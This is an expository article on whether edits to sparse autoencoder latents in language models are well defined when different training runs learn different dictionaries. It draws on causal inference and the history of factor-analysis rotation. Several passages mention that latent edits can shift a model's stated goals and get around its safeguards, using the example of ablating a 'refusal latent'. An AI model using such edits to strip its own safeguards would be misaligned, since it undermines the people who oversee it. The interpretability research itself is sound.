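# Are edits to sparse autoencoder latents well defined when the dictionary is not unique?

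## What sparse dictionaries are and how their latents are edited

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers interpret the model by checking which directions are present on a given input. They also edit the model by removing a direction or adding more of it, then observing how the output changes. Whether such an edit is well defined depends on where the directions come from, and two SAEs trained on the same model generally learn different sets.

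### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the activation vector. Many sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, the residual stream vector has 3,584 entries.

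The individual entries of an activation vector often have no clear meaning. In some parts of the network, each entry is the output of a single neuron. A few neurons have a clear subject, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to things with no visible connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We have even less reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to be meaningful, because nothing in the architecture singles out its axes. If one rotated the axes and undid the rotation in the weights that read from the stream, the model would behave identically.

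The standard explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this happening in very small networks. When a network had to store five input quantities in two dimensions and all five were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The drawback is interference, since reading off one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours, but this matters little if the neighbours are rarely present together. Large models have far more room for superposition, because although a space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular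 ones grows exponentially with n.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and that a method built to undo superposition can return interpretable directions even when no superposition is present.

### The autoencoder

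Let x be an activation vector with n entries. An SAE has m latents, where m is usually much larger than n. Its first half, the encoder, computes one number per latent:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The activation function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The resulting list f(x) is the code for that input. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the code:

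$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when active. A latent consists of a row of the encoder matrix, a decoder direction and an activation value that varies with the input. The dictionary is the set of all decoder directions.

Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small over billions of activation vectors. In the basic version, with every decoder direction held at length 1, the loss is

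$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Without the fixed length, training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking their values and lengthening the directions to match. The loss does not measure what the model later does with x or whether the directions are meaningful.

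A toy example with two dimensions and three latents shows how to compute the code, reconstruction and loss. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder rows are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder biases are 0, 0 and −0.5, and there is no decoder bias. For the input x = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for the first latent, −3 + 4 = 1 for the second and 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5 for the third. The activation function replaces the negative number with zero, giving the code (0, 1, 4.5). The decoder returns 1 × (0, 1) + 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 4.6). The squared error is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55, for a loss of 1.

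These three directions could also have rebuilt x exactly in more than one way, such as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Whenever a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, some vectors can be written as more than one sum. The vector does not determine which sum is right, but the penalty is lower for the second sum because its values add up to 5 rather than 7.

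SAEs differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse, and Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, go through the common designs:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the version above, zeroes negative values and charges for the sum of the rest, which has the side effect of pushing every value below what it should be.
- TopK drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest values for each input.
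- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, k per input on average, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the value becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged.

Two figures usually describe the result. One is the average number of latents active on a token. The other is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

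$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. So up to a third of the variation fell outside the dictionary altogether. Many latents were also dead, meaning that they never became active over ten million tokens: about 2% in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest.

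### How a latent gets its name

Training produces numbered vectors, which researchers name afterwards. The oldest way to name a latent is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent's value is highest, and look for what they share. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one latent had Arabic script in nearly all its top passages. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The figure was 98% where the latent was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. This pattern is typical, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also found that passages from the upper part of a latent's range are easier to interpret. A name taken from the top passages therefore fits the latent's high values better than its low ones.

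People can't read passages for millions of latents, so language models do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely used pipeline. A language model receives 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a brief explanation of what they have in common. A second model then receives the explanation and fresh passages. In detection scoring, it predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in each passage, and in fuzzing, whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A latent with the explanation "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 for detection and 0.88 for fuzzing, while another, whose explanation was a vague list of kinds of noun, scored 0.68 and 0.56. The scores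 correlate moderately with human ratings (rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing).

More recent work gives reasons to read these scores cautiously. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring pipeline affect the scores more than the SAE's design does. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trained a small scorer on stored test items with no explanation attached, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations. Evidently, much of a score can come from how the test items are put together. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) improved on explanations written in one go by having AI agents propose rival explanations and test them with targeted prompts.

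Detection and fuzzing scores are also an incomplete guide to editing, because they concern when a latent is active, while an edit changes what happens afterward. Paulo and colleagues also scored explanations by how well they described the effect of intervening on a latent, and found that these scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One of their latents, with a detection score of 0.6, makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Some researchers therefore name latents by listing the words whose probability the decoder direction raises most. Even an excellent score of either kind applies to a single latent in a single dictionary, and is not evidence that a second SAE would contain the same latent.

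### What people edit latents for

Three edits are common. Ablation subtracts a latent's contribution from the activation, clamping sets the latent's value to a chosen number, and steering adds a fixed multiple of the latent's direction to the activation, regardless of the latent's value.

The first use of edits is to test whether a latent's label is right. Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. They also held the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, to see whether it would produce Arabic. Since the dictionary's training never uses the model's output, success in such tests is evidence that the direction affects that output and is more than a pattern in the data. For any claim that a latent stands for a concept, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the latent removes the concept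 from the model's responses, whether activating it alone is enough to produce the behaviour, and whether the effect stays within the concept.

The second use is to change behaviour. The best-known example is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where researchers clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. They also clamped a latent that is active on programming errors. Setting it high on correct code made the model invent an error message, while setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the fault. The same paper reports that edits can shift a model's demeanour, stated goals and biases, and can get around its safeguards. Safety researchers are therefore interested in using such edits to suppress harmful behaviour or erase dangerous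 knowledge.

These demonstrations are striking, but the researchers picked several of the latents because they were easy to interpret, and each demonstration edits a latent from a single dictionary.

### The hope for a complete list

Early work on SAEs aimed to find the directions that a network itself uses, not just directions that are useful to edit. The interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* started with artificial data generated from known directions and showed that an SAE could recover them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stated the corresponding goal for real networks, that the dictionary should contain a close approximation of every direction the network uses. Read strictly, this goal allows any number of extra latents that match nothing. Bricken and colleagues went further and conjectured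 that there is "some idealized set of features" that training would return if the dictionary could be unlimited in size, and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set. Bricken and colleagues did not claim to know that the set exists, and they took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and no member divides into smaller parts. They argue that sparse autoencoders do not find such units.

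An edit to a latent seems well defined only if the model computes with a fixed list of directions and the SAE has found that list. Suppose an engineer ablates "the refusal latent" and reports that the model has stopped refusing requests. If the SAE has found such a list, the engineer has removed one item from it, and anyone with a good SAE can do the same. If there is no such list, the engineer has removed whatever direction one training run produced. A colleague whose SAE is just as good by every figure above might remove a different vector, with different side effects, and describe the result in the same words. The edit could still be useful, but "the model without refusal" would no longer refer to a single model.

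The dictionary depends partly on two settings of the training run, the seed and the dictionary size. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights. A new seed yields a new dictionary even when the data, design and loss are unchanged, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same. The dictionary size is the number of latents, m, which researchers choose. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on one layer of 512 neurons, and the public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models have from about 16,000 to a million latents. A larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad one, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and advise trying several. Neither the seed nor the size is a property of the language model that the edit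 is meant to change.

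## Stating what the edit does and what would make it well defined

An instruction such as "ablate the refusal latent" leaves several choices open, and each choice changes the vector that the model's later layers receive. Once someone has made those choices, the edit is plain arithmetic. It can be fully specified in this sense even if a colleague with a different dictionary would change the model differently, or if the change affects more than refusal.

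### The arithmetic of the three edits

Take one token with activation vector x, and let x′ be the vector that the next layer receives after an edit to latent i.

Ablation gives

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Clamping to the value c gives

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

Steering by α gives

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Ablation is clamping with c = 0. On a token where the latent is inactive, ablation does nothing, while clamping to 10 and steering by 10 both add ten times the latent's direction. In the toy example with x = (3, 4), the third latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 4.5. Ablating it leaves (0.3, 0.4), clamping it to 10 gives (6.3, 8.4), and steering by 10 gives (9, 12).

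All three formulas leave the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, in the activation. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, edits this way, subtracting one latent's contribution from every token of a layer and running the later layers on what remains. The alternative is to change the latent's value in the code, decode, and pass the edited reconstruction onward in place of $x$, which also drops the error. In the toy example the reconstruction was (2.7, 4.6), so removing the third latent's term from it would leave (0, 1), whereas removing the term from $x$ leaves (0.3, 0.4).

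Substituting the reconstruction for the original activations changes the model even when no latent is edited. With the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, this could remove up to a third of the variation in the activations. The right baseline for an edit made by substitution is therefore the model running on the unedited reconstruction. Otherwise, the effects of dropping the reconstruction error will be wrongly attributed to the latent.

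### Which parts of the autoencoder each edit uses

Steering needs only the decoder direction and a number to scale it by. Ablation and clamping also need the code, so they depend on the encoder row, the bias and the activation function. In a TopK SAE they also depend on the other latents, since a latent's value drops to zero whenever k others are larger.

In the toy dictionary, which has two exact sums for (3, 4), the effect of ablating the third latent depends on which code the encoder returns. If it returns the sum of the first two directions, the ablation does nothing. If it returns the third direction alone, the ablation removes the whole vector. Steering along the third direction adds the same thing in both cases. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable for some dictionaries. With these dictionaries, any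 continuous encoder that uses every latent has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. So even a perfectly reproducible set of directions would not guarantee reproducible ablations.

Li tested this directly by copying trained SAEs, keeping every decoder direction, and shuffling the encoder rows among the latents. Each latent then had a partner in the copy with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 ablations he compared had nearly the same effect as ablating the partner. Steering along those directions by a fixed amount would have produced identical edits in the original and the copy.

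Unlike ablation, steering and clamping have strengths measured in units that the dictionary sets. If someone halves the length of a ReLU latent's decoder direction and doubles its encoder row and bias, the latent's contribution to every token stays the same, and so does the effect of ablating it (Li confirmed this on rescaled copies, where all 640 pairs agreed). But steering by 10 adds half as much as before, and clamping the latent to 10 is a different edit. Fixing all directions at length 1 removes the problem. So does stating a clamp relative to the latent's own range, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

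### Three questions behind "well defined"

Someone who asks whether an edit is well defined could be asking any of these:

1. Given one dictionary, does the instruction pick out a single operation?
2. Would every equally good dictionary give the same effect, within a stated tolerance?
3. Does the edit act on the named concept and on nothing else?

An edit always defines a single operation, provided the instruction specifies the dictionary, the layer, the latent, the tokens, the strength and the treatment of the error. The formulas then return one vector for each x, and anyone with the same weights can reproduce it up to rounding.

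Agreement across dictionaries takes more setting up. One has to decide which dictionaries count as equally good, which latent in the other dictionary is the counterpart, where to measure the effect, and how much difference to accept. Li worked with vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a set of vectors. He compared SAEs of equal size that he had trained on the same layer from different seeds. For the counterpart he used the match from a one-to-one pairing that makes the summed decoder cosines as large as possible. He measured the effect δ of an ablation as the change in the encoder's final output, and scored the effect δ′ of the matching ablation by

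$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the first effect. Doing nothing at all scores 1. A matching edit with the right direction and half the size scores exactly 0.25 and just passes. The bound is Li's choice and a fairly generous one. Under it, between 12% and 70% of matched ablations carried over, depending on the setting.

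This is a weaker requirement than identifiability as Nelson and colleagues define it, which requires two independently trained SAEs to agree on all directions and all codes, up to order and sign and within small margins. A single edit requires only one latent's contributions to agree, so it could be perfectly reproducible in a dictionary that is mostly unstable.

Comparing dictionaries can't show whether the edit affects only the labeled concept. If two concepts nearly always occur together in the training text, every SAE might merge them into one latent. Ablating that latent would then have the same effect in every dictionary, even though a label naming only one of the concepts would be wrong.

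### Two dictionaries for one activation

A small example shows how the three questions differ. Let the activation be x = (3, 1). Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B has (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Turning A's directions by 45 degrees and flipping one of them gives B's. Factor analysts call this kind of change rotation.

In A the code is (3, 1). In B it is (2.83, 1.41), because the products of x with the two directions are 4/√2 and 2/√2. Both dictionaries rebuild x exactly with two active latents, so a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 would have the same loss on this input with either one. An L1 penalty would slightly favour A, whose values add up to 4 rather than 4.24. More data could favour one dictionary more strongly, since a point on one of A's axes takes one latent in A and two in B, and the reverse holds on the diagonals.

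Ablating the first latent removes 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) in A and 2.83 × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2) in B. The two edits differ by (1, −2), which has squared length 5, and the first edit has squared length 9. The relative squared error is therefore 5/9, or about 0.56, more than twice Li's bound.

| Edit | Change in A | Change in B | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the first latent | (−3, 0) | (−2, −2) | 0.56 |
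| Steer by 3 along the first direction | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) | 0.59 |
| Clamp the first latent to 30 | (27, 0) | (19.2, 19.2) | 0.59 |
| Ablate both latents | (−3, −1) | (−3, −1) | 0 |

Choosing B's second direction as the counterpart does not help. It has the same cosine with (1, 0), 0.707, and ablating it removes (1, −1), whose squared distance from (3, 0) is again 5/9 of the squared length of (3, 0). No single latent in B has the same effect when ablated as A's first latent. But ablating both latents removes the same vector in either dictionary, because the two pairs of directions span the same plane.

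Li's formula for the error at the edited layer shows where the disagreement comes from. With unit-length directions it equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' values across tokens, and r is the size of the second latent's values relative to the first's. The example has only one input, so ρ = 1, and with r = 0.943 and c = 0.707 the formula gives 5/9. For steering at equal strength, r and ρ are both 1 and the error simplifies to 2(1 − c), so meeting the 0.25 bound at the edited layer requires c to be at least 0.875. A very strong clamp behaves almost like steering, as the table shows, because the latent's original value is small compared with the value it is set to. For ablation, no threshold on c alone is enough, because two latents with the same decoder direction can still miss the bound if they are active on different tokens.

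Asking whether an edit removes a concept requires an assumption about how the model uses the activation. Suppose the later layers use the first coordinate as a measure of how dangerous a request is and the second as a measure of how formal its wording is. A's ablation takes danger from 3 to 0 and leaves formality at 1. B's ablation removes only part of the danger and changes formality from 1 to −1. If the later layers used B's directions instead, A's ablation would be the one that also changes the other property. We can't determine from the two codes which of these is the case.

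An edit can also meet the tolerance and still have a side effect. Ablating both of B's latents removes (3, 1), which differs from A's single ablation by only (0, 1). The error is 1/9, well within the bound, but the edit erases formality completely. A small relative error limits only the total difference between two edits, so one of them can still remove a concept that makes up little of the activation.

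### Ambiguous manipulations in causal inference

Medicine and social science have long had a version of this problem. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe researchers who find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so trials of "lowering cholesterol" get different results. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect.

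In their numerical version, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium therefore depends on which combination produces it. They accept as an answer the whole range of results, an average weighted by how likely each combination is, or "can't tell". They call it misleading to report one of the two numbers without mentioning the other. A randomized trial gives that kind of answer, because nothing in its results indicates that they depended on how the trial changed cholesterol.

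Ambiguity about the means does not always matter. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a case in which both routes to medium cholesterol give a heart disease probability of 0.3. The effect on heart disease is then determinate, but the effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, still varies with the route. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong defines an intervention as well defined only with respect to a particular effect. He also allows some variation, because coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases.

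Hernán and Taubman argued in 2008 that the effect of body mass index on mortality is not well defined, because exercise and surgery can bring a person to the same index with different chances of survival. Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that they have confused a state with the means of reaching it. In his framework, the effect of obesity is what would follow if nature set obesity to a given level by a minimal change and left everything else intact. He attributes the side effects of diet and exercise to those interventions, not to obesity. He grants that body mass index is a coarse measure of obesity, which should ideally be represented as a vector of many factors.

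Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, raise another objection, that the demand for a well-specified intervention has no natural stopping point. If "obesity" is too vague because there are many ways to lose weight, then "exercise" is too vague because there are many ways to exercise, and so is "running". They add that the means sometimes hardly matters. For example, drugs with quite different mechanisms lower blood pressure, and patients generally benefit whichever one they take.

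### How far the comparison holds for exact vector edits

The comparison with cholesterol fails in one respect, because subtracting (3, 0) from an activation fixes every entry of the result. A dietitian who lowers total cholesterol does not choose how LDL and HDL change, and may not know they exist. The regress that Vandenbroucke and colleagues describe also stops here, because there is no finer description of the activation left to specify. Ablating a numbered latent in a named SAE is unambiguous by the standard of Spirtes and Scheines.

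The ambiguity returns as soon as the engineer describes the edit by its concept. Each dictionary gives one way to "remove refusal", much as each diet gives one way to "lower cholesterol", and an experiment with one dictionary doesn't show what the others would have done. Pearl's reply helps only a little here, because it works well for a quantity like air pressure, which physics defines independently of any method of changing it, while a latent is defined only by its dictionary. The concept of refusal might have an independent definition if the model computes with a fixed quantity for it, but an unstable dictionary puts that in doubt. Until someone establishes that it does, it is sounder to follow what Spirtes and Scheines recommend for cholesterol, which here means repeating the edit in several dictionaries and reporting the range.

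Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* gives a closer parallel than cholesterol, because its redescription loses no information. Two particles sit at positions 2 and 3. One can describe the same system by C, twice the first position plus the second, and D, the first position plus twice the second, so C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Conversely, changing C while holding D fixed moves both particles. An action on one variable in either description is therefore an action on two variables in the other. Likewise, ablating a single latent in dictionary A changes the activation's coordinates along both of B's directions, from 2.83 and 1.41 to 0.71 and −0.71.

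Spirtes concedes that the positions seem to be the right variables in this case, because the particles occupy separate places. He doubts that this test is much use for psychological or social variables, which do not. The test doesn't work for latents, because their directions share the entries of a single vector. Preferring one dictionary's description over another's therefore requires some other reason, such as evidence about how later layers use the activation.

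Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both soft and "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. Dong describes a soft intervention as one that influences a variable without cutting off its usual causes. Steering is soft in this sense because it adds to the value the input has already produced, while clamping and ablation override that value at the edited layer.

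An exact edit can still be fat-handed, changing latents other than its target. In the three-latent toy example, ablating the third latent turns (3, 4) into (0.3, 0.4). When the encoder is run again on the result, the second latent's value drops from 1 to 0.1, although the edit targeted only the third. This happens whenever one latent's direction is not perpendicular to another's encoder row, which is normal in a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. An engineer can compute every latent's new value, at the edited layer and at later ones, whereas a psychologist often cannot tell what else an intervention changed. But what counts as a side effect still depends on which dictionary's latents the engineer computes.

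### Checking for effects beyond the named concept

Without a privileged list of variables, the practical substitute is to test behaviour. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that grades SAE latents against standards from several sciences, proposes a grid of three edits and three tasks. The edits are ablating the named latent, clamping it, and ablating a neighbouring latent. Each is tested on the task in the label, a related task and an unrelated one. For a "deception" latent, the related task might involve sarcasm or fiction. By the page's count, even the best-studied latents have results in only two of the nine cells, those for ablating and clamping the named latent on its own task. The page offers no survey to support its sweeping verdicts, but the grid is a sensible design. Without results in the other cells, a latent labelled "deception" could as well be one for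 formal language with negation.

The answer also depends on the strength of the edit. Mechanistic Validity describes typical strong latents as producing clearly on-topic text when clamped at about five times their usual activation, and repetitive or incoherent text at ten times or more. At that point the edit damages the model's output in general, whatever the latent stands for. A claim that an edit affects only one concept therefore needs to state the strength tested, and the tests need to measure fluency and factual accuracy as well.

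## Why factor loadings are not unique and how analysts chose among them

Psychologists have argued since the early 1930s about the problem illustrated by the two dictionaries that rebuild (3, 1) equally well. They study mental tests using factor analysis, which expresses each test score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities. Quite different lists of abilities can account for the same scores, so what it means to "take away the first ability" depends on which list the analyst uses.

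### The factor model and its rotations

Let x be one person's scores on p tests, each on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. The common factor model is

$$x = L f + e$$

Here f holds the person's values on k factors, where k is smaller than p. The entries of the matrix L are the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e holds whatever is peculiar to each test, including chance error. In the basic version the factors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other and with e. The correlations among the tests are then

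$$\Sigma = L L^{\top} + \Psi$$

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with the variances of e. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, points out that the model can be seen as a linear autoencoder. Each column of L corresponds to a decoder direction, and f corresponds to the code.

Now let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning one that turns or reflects the axes but keeps lengths and right angles, so that $QQ^{\top} = I$. Then

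$$L f = (LQ)(Q^{\top} f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (LQ)(LQ)^{\top} = L Q Q^{\top} L^{\top} = L L^{\top}$$

The new factors $Q^{\top}f$ are again uncorrelated with variance 1, and the loadings LQ imply the same correlations as L, so more data can't help an analyst who looks only at correlations choose between them. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931), pictured each test as a point on a ball, with the correlation between two tests equal to the cosine of the angle between their points. The correlations fix the angles, but the location of the axes is "arbitrary and not at all given by the intercorrelations".

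If the factors may correlate, the analyst has even more freedom, because any invertible matrix can replace Q. According to Peeters, fixing the axes of k factors takes at least k² − k extra restrictions, which is 2 for two factors and 9,900 for a hundred. A separate problem is that the model does not determine a person's factor scores f even when the axes are fixed.

### Removing a factor from four tests

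Suppose two verbal tests each have loadings (0.7, 0.4) on two factors, and two spatial tests each have loadings (0.7, −0.4). The two verbal tests correlate at 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65, as do the two spatial tests. A verbal test correlates with a spatial one at 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33. These loadings look like one general ability, on which all four tests depend equally, plus a contrast between verbal and spatial skill.

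Turning the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one of them changes the verbal tests' loadings to (0.7 + 0.4)/√2 = 0.78 on the first factor and (0.7 − 0.4)/√2 = 0.21 on the second. The spatial tests' loadings are the reverse. A verbal and a spatial ability have replaced the general ability, but the implied correlations are still 0.65 and 0.33. In a third description, the two abilities correlate at 0.51, which allows each test to load 0.81 on its own ability and zero on the other.

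For someone whose general ability is two standard deviations above average and whose contrast is zero, the factors contribute 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to each of the four scores. The last column of the table shows what remains of each contribution after an analyst removes the first factor.

| Description | Verbal tests load | Spatial tests load | Left after removing the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability and a contrast | (0.70, 0.40) | (0.70, −0.40) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
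| Two uncorrelated abilities | (0.78, 0.21) | (0.21, 0.78) | 0.3, 0.3, 1.1, 1.1 |
| Two correlated abilities | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0, 0, 1.4, 1.4 |

Averaged over a whole population, Li's relative squared error between removing general ability and removing the uncorrelated verbal ability is 0.66, far above Li's bound of 0.25. The error between the two versions of "removing verbal ability" is only 0.14, which is within the bound. Analysts are free to choose the axes, but some choices are much closer to each other than others are, and two analysts who both pick a verbal ability can roughly agree about what removing it does.

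The non-uniqueness of factor loadings matters to analysts who want to act on the factors, though those who only want to summarize scores can ignore it. *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2008), a set of Carnegie Mellon University course notes, illustrates the problem with a diagram of a factor model in which arrows run from factors to measurements. After two of the factors are rotated, a measurement that depended on one factor depends on two, yet the model fits exactly as well as before. Someone who reads the arrows as causes would therefore draw different conclusions about the effect of intervening on a factor.

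### One general ability or several

Charles Spearman had proposed in 1904 that a single general factor, which he called g, runs through all intellectual tests. His criterion for a single common factor used sets of four tests. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, then for any four tests

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} - r_{13}\,r_{24} = 0$$

and the same holds for the other pairings. In the example above the difference is 0.65² − 0.33² = 0.31, so one factor is not enough.

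Real batteries of tests usually failed the criterion as well. Thurstone (1934) wrote in *The Vectors of Mind* that investigators who wanted to prove g then blamed the tests, and those who wanted to disprove it announced that there was no g. He thought both were wrong, because a failure shows only that more than one common factor is needed to describe the tests, and one of those factors may still be general intelligence. He accepted that mental tests nearly always correlate positively, which makes it possible to describe them with one conspicuous factor and some smaller ones, but he objected to treating that description as the one required by the data.

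He argued that one can assemble several test batteries that each pass Spearman's criterion, so that each has its own single factor. When one mixes tests from different batteries, the criterion fails, and someone has to decide which factor is g. Thurstone reports that Spearman took a set of perceptual tests as the reference and called the other factors special abilities. Thurstone replied that this choice of axis was "statistically arbitrary", since one could just as well start from verbal or arithmetical ability. There might be psychological reasons to prefer the perceptual axis, but they could not be derived from the correlations.

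Thurstone also reanalysed twenty tests that William Brown had used to support the single-factor theory. He found that two factors were enough and that the tests fell into a verbal cluster and a perceptual one. Brown had identified one of these clusters with g, the general factor.

At this stage Thurstone proposed defining abilities by the clusters, because rotating the axes doesn't change the angles between them. In the four-test example, the verbal and spatial clusters are about 60 degrees apart in every rotation. This avoids an arbitrary choice of axes, but the resulting abilities are correlated, because two axes at right angles can't pass through both clusters. He took the correlation as a sign that psychologists would eventually have to look for more fundamental categories.

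Even if a battery of tests passes Spearman's criterion, that does not establish a single cause. The Carnegie Mellon University notes describe a rival model from Godfrey Thomson, in which each test draws on a random sample from a huge pool of small, independent causes. This produces almost exactly the same correlations as one general factor would. Thomson checked this in 1916 with a deck of cards and 5,220 rolls of dice. If he was right about mental tests, removing g would mean changing a great many small causes at once.

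### Simple structure and varimax

By 1935 Thurstone had a rule for placing the axes, which he called simple structure: choose the rotation in which as many loadings as possible are zero, so that each test depends on few factors. Rohe and Zeng (2022), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reprint the five criteria from his 1947 book. In plain terms they are:

1. Every test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
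2. Every factor has at least as many zero loadings as there are factors, on tests that are suitably different from one another.
3. For any two factors, several tests load on one and not the other.
4. When there are four or more factors, a large share of the tests load on neither member of any given pair.
5. Only a few tests load on both.

The second criterion, as Thurstone worded it, requires more linearly independent rows than can exist. When the criteria hold, a plot of the loadings on any two factors shows most points near the origin or along two streaks running out from it, and the axes should follow the streaks. Thurstone believed his criteria probably made the solution unique, but he had no proof. He was surprised that the idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

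Part of the trouble was that analysts rotated by hand, looking at plots and deciding when the result was simple enough. Henry Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, replaced this judgment with a number to maximize. For p tests and k factors with loadings $l_{ij}$, the varimax criterion is

$$V = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} l_{ij}^{4} - \left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} l_{ij}^{2}\right)^{2}\right]$$

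Varimax rotates the factors to maximize V, the variance of each factor's squared loadings, summed over the factors. This variance is large when some loadings are big and the rest are near zero. In the four-test example, the squared loadings in the general-ability solution are all 0.49 in the first column and all 0.16 in the second, so V = 0, the lowest possible value. After a rotation of θ degrees, V is 0.157 × sin²(2θ), which peaks at 45 degrees. Varimax therefore rotates the factors by 45 degrees and gives the solution with two uncorrelated abilities.

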